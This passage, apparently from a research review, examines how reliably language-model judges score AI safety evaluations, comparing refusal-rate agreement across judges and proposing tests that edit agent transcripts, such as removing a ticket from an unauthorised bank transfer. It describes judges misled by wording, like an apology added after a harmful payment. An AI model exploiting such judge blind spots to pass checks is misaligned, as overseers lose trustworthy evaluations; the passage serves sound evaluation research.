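Here q is the average of the two judges' refusal rates. The researchers publish the agreement and AC1 for each model, so we can solve for q and estimate the refusal rate under the second judge. For Qwen3-8B, the judges agreed on 29 of 40 replies and AC1 was 0.622, which gives a q of 0.84. If Qwen3Guard's rate in the sample was the same as in the main results (97%), the second judge's rate was about 70%. The table shows this estimate for the four models with the most disagreement:

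| Model | Replies agreed on | AC1 | Chat refusals, Qwen3Guard | Chat refusals, Llama (estimate) | Refusals when told to use tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-8B | 27 of 40 | 0.40 | 73% | 55% | 45% |
| Qwen3-8B | 29 of 40 | 0.62 | 97% | 70% | 54% |
| Qwen3-32B | 32 of 40 | 0.74 | 97% | 78% | 30% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35 of 40 | 0.85 | 94% | 88% | 10% |

With the second judge, the drop in refusal from chat to tool use would shrink from 27 points to about 10 for Ministral-3-8B, and from 43 to about 17 for Qwen3-8B. The drop would remain large for the other two models. These estimates are rough because a rate based on 40 replies is uncertain by about 14 points either way.

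The second judge, Llama-3.1-8B, is not necessarily better than Qwen3Guard, since it is a small general-purpose model and Qwen3Guard is a safety classifier. Qwen3-8B also mentioned harm in nearly all its chat replies, which supports Qwen3Guard's verdicts, although a reply can mention harm and then help anyway. Human labels for the disputed replies would show how much of the gap is real.

Rodríguez and colleagues describe agreement between the judges as high for every model except Ministral. They suggest that Ministral differs because it refuses less consistently in chat and so produces more borderline replies. That may be right, but it does not explain why the judges disagreed on 11 of 40 replies from Qwen3-8B, which, according to the first judge, nearly always refuses.

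Agreement was better on Gupta and colleagues' chat labels. Claude Fable 5 checked 538 of Claude Opus 5's verdicts and agreed with 97.4% of them, with a kappa of 0.94. Both judges come from Anthropic, so they may share errors that this check cannot detect.

A small error rate affects some results more than others. Suppose the second judge changed the same 2.6% of verdicts on each model's 384 harmful chat requests, or about 10 requests. In the worst case, the model would have made an unsafe tool call on all 10. Qwen3-14B's conditioned divergence would then move from 52% to between 50% and 54%, and Command R's from 10% to between 6% and 13%. The finding that Qwen diverges far more than Command R would therefore hold, but Command R's figure is imprecise.

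Gupta and colleagues also replaced an earlier set of refusal labels and tested whether their activation analysis depended on the labels. They recomputed the direction that separates refused from accepted harmful requests, and its cosine similarity to the old direction was 0.96 to 0.98 in all five models. The direction is an average over many requests, so it can stay stable even when some individual labels change.

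### When scores hold

One hypothesis is that a safety score stays the same under a new judge when the record of tool calls is enough to decide whether a run was safe, and changes when the judge has to interpret intent or partial completion. The first part is true by design when the evaluator is a set of fixed rules. It is nearly true of TACT-Bench, where Hashemi Rad and colleagues use GPT-4.1 only to compare free-text fields, so replacing GPT-4.1 could not cause a run with a forbidden call to be scored as safe.

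TACT-Bench's second measure is probably more sensitive to the choice of evaluator. It gives an agent credit for explicitly refusing an attack, in proportion to how well the agent handles matching harmless tasks. Tool names and database records cannot show whether an agent explicitly refused or just did nothing, so the evaluator has to read the agent's words.

The more interesting question is whether judges that are language models also agree more often when the record is decisive. These are the results that bear on it, including three from earlier sections:

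| Runs | What the judges had to decide | Result | Fits the hypothesis? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two small Llama models with a web tool | Whether partial help was harmful | Kappa of 0.52 and 0.63 | Yes |
| Small model representing a person | Whether the agent was loyal and helpful | Reduction in failures of 8.6 with one judge, 1.2 with the other | Yes |
| Test conversations for collections of tools | Tool use and coherence, scored separately | Rank correlation of 0.86 for tool use, 0.46 for coherence | Yes |
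| Simulated banking | Whether each grading criterion was met | 96.4% agreement, but the top two models swapped places | Unclear |
| Guarded agents on AgentHarm | Whether the agent refused in text | Rates changed by at most 0.2 points | No |
| GPT-4.1 with a web tool | Whether a written answer was harmful | Kappa of 0.97 | No |
| Customer service | Whether the run was correct, given the policy | One judge failed none of 55 correct runs, another failed 40 | No |

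The test conversations come closest to a controlled comparison, because the same two judges scored both measures on the same text. But they were not safety tests, and tool use may be easier to judge than coherence for other reasons.

The exceptions are AgentHarm and GPT-4.1, where the judges had to interpret text and still agreed almost perfectly. The AgentHarm result is easy to explain because nearly all the runs had the same outcome. The GPT-4.1 result is harder to explain, but it suggests that written answers can be as easy to judge as tool calls when they are clearly harmful or clearly harmless.

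In the customer-service study, the two judges disagreed even though both had complete transcripts and the company's policy. A full record of the agent's actions does not ensure agreement if judges apply the rules differently.

A better version of the hypothesis is that scores hold when few transcripts are borderline between success and failure. A tool record helps if success is defined as an exact condition on that record, such as an empty ticket field in a bank transfer, because hardly any transcripts will be borderline. It helps much less if the judge must decide whether a manager's vague message counted as approval. This version fits the disagreement on the two Llama models and the agreement on GPT-4.1. It also fits the customer-service runs if the policy left many cases open to interpretation, which is plausible but untested.

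It would also explain why the same pair of judges can work well for one system and badly for another. If training or a new attack produces more half-finished or evasive answers, the same judges will agree less often. Checking their agreement on an older model would then give false reassurance about a newer one.

A direct test could give two judges the same set of agent transcripts, with roughly equal numbers of successes and failures, and ask whether the agent called a particular function with a particular argument, whether it refused, and how far it helped the user do harm. People would mark the borderline transcripts in advance. If the original hypothesis is right, the judges should agree more about the function call than about the other two questions, even in clear cases. If the difference comes mainly from borderline transcripts, most of it should disappear once they are removed.

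### Testing a judge with edited transcripts

A second judge is a poor check on the first if both make the same mistakes. The Judge Reliability Harness, a software tool for testing judges, instead edits agent transcripts so that the right verdict is known, then tests whether the judge gives it.

In the bank transfer example, a tester could start with a run in which the agent obtained a valid ticket and made an authorised payment, then make two kinds of edits to it.

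The tester could make edits that should change the verdict, such as deleting the ticket number from the transfer call or replacing the approved account with another. A judge that still passes the edited run has missed a violation. Adding a valid ticket to a run that lacked one tests for false alarms, provided the rest of the transcript also shows that a manager approved the payment.

Other edits should leave the verdict unchanged, such as rewording the agent's final message or adding an apologetic refusal after an unauthorised payment has gone through. A judge that changes its verdict after such an edit is responding to the wording rather than what the agent did. The experiments in the previous section used the same method when they added apologies to harmful chat replies.

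Both kinds of test are necessary because a judge that fails every run would catch all the added violations, and a judge that never changes its verdict would pass every rewording test. A judge's sensitivity on these transcripts is the share of added violations it catches, and its false-positive rate is the share of authorised runs it wrongly fails.

A judge's accuracy on edited transcripts may not carry over to real runs. An edit can leave contradictions, such as a deleted ticket number that the agent quotes two messages later, and a judge might flag the transcript because of the contradiction rather than the violation. Violations added by editing also tend to be clear-cut, while judges seem to disagree most about borderline behaviour. A judge that fails on edited transcripts is therefore probably unreliable, but one that passes still needs checking against human labels on real runs, including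 ambiguous ones.
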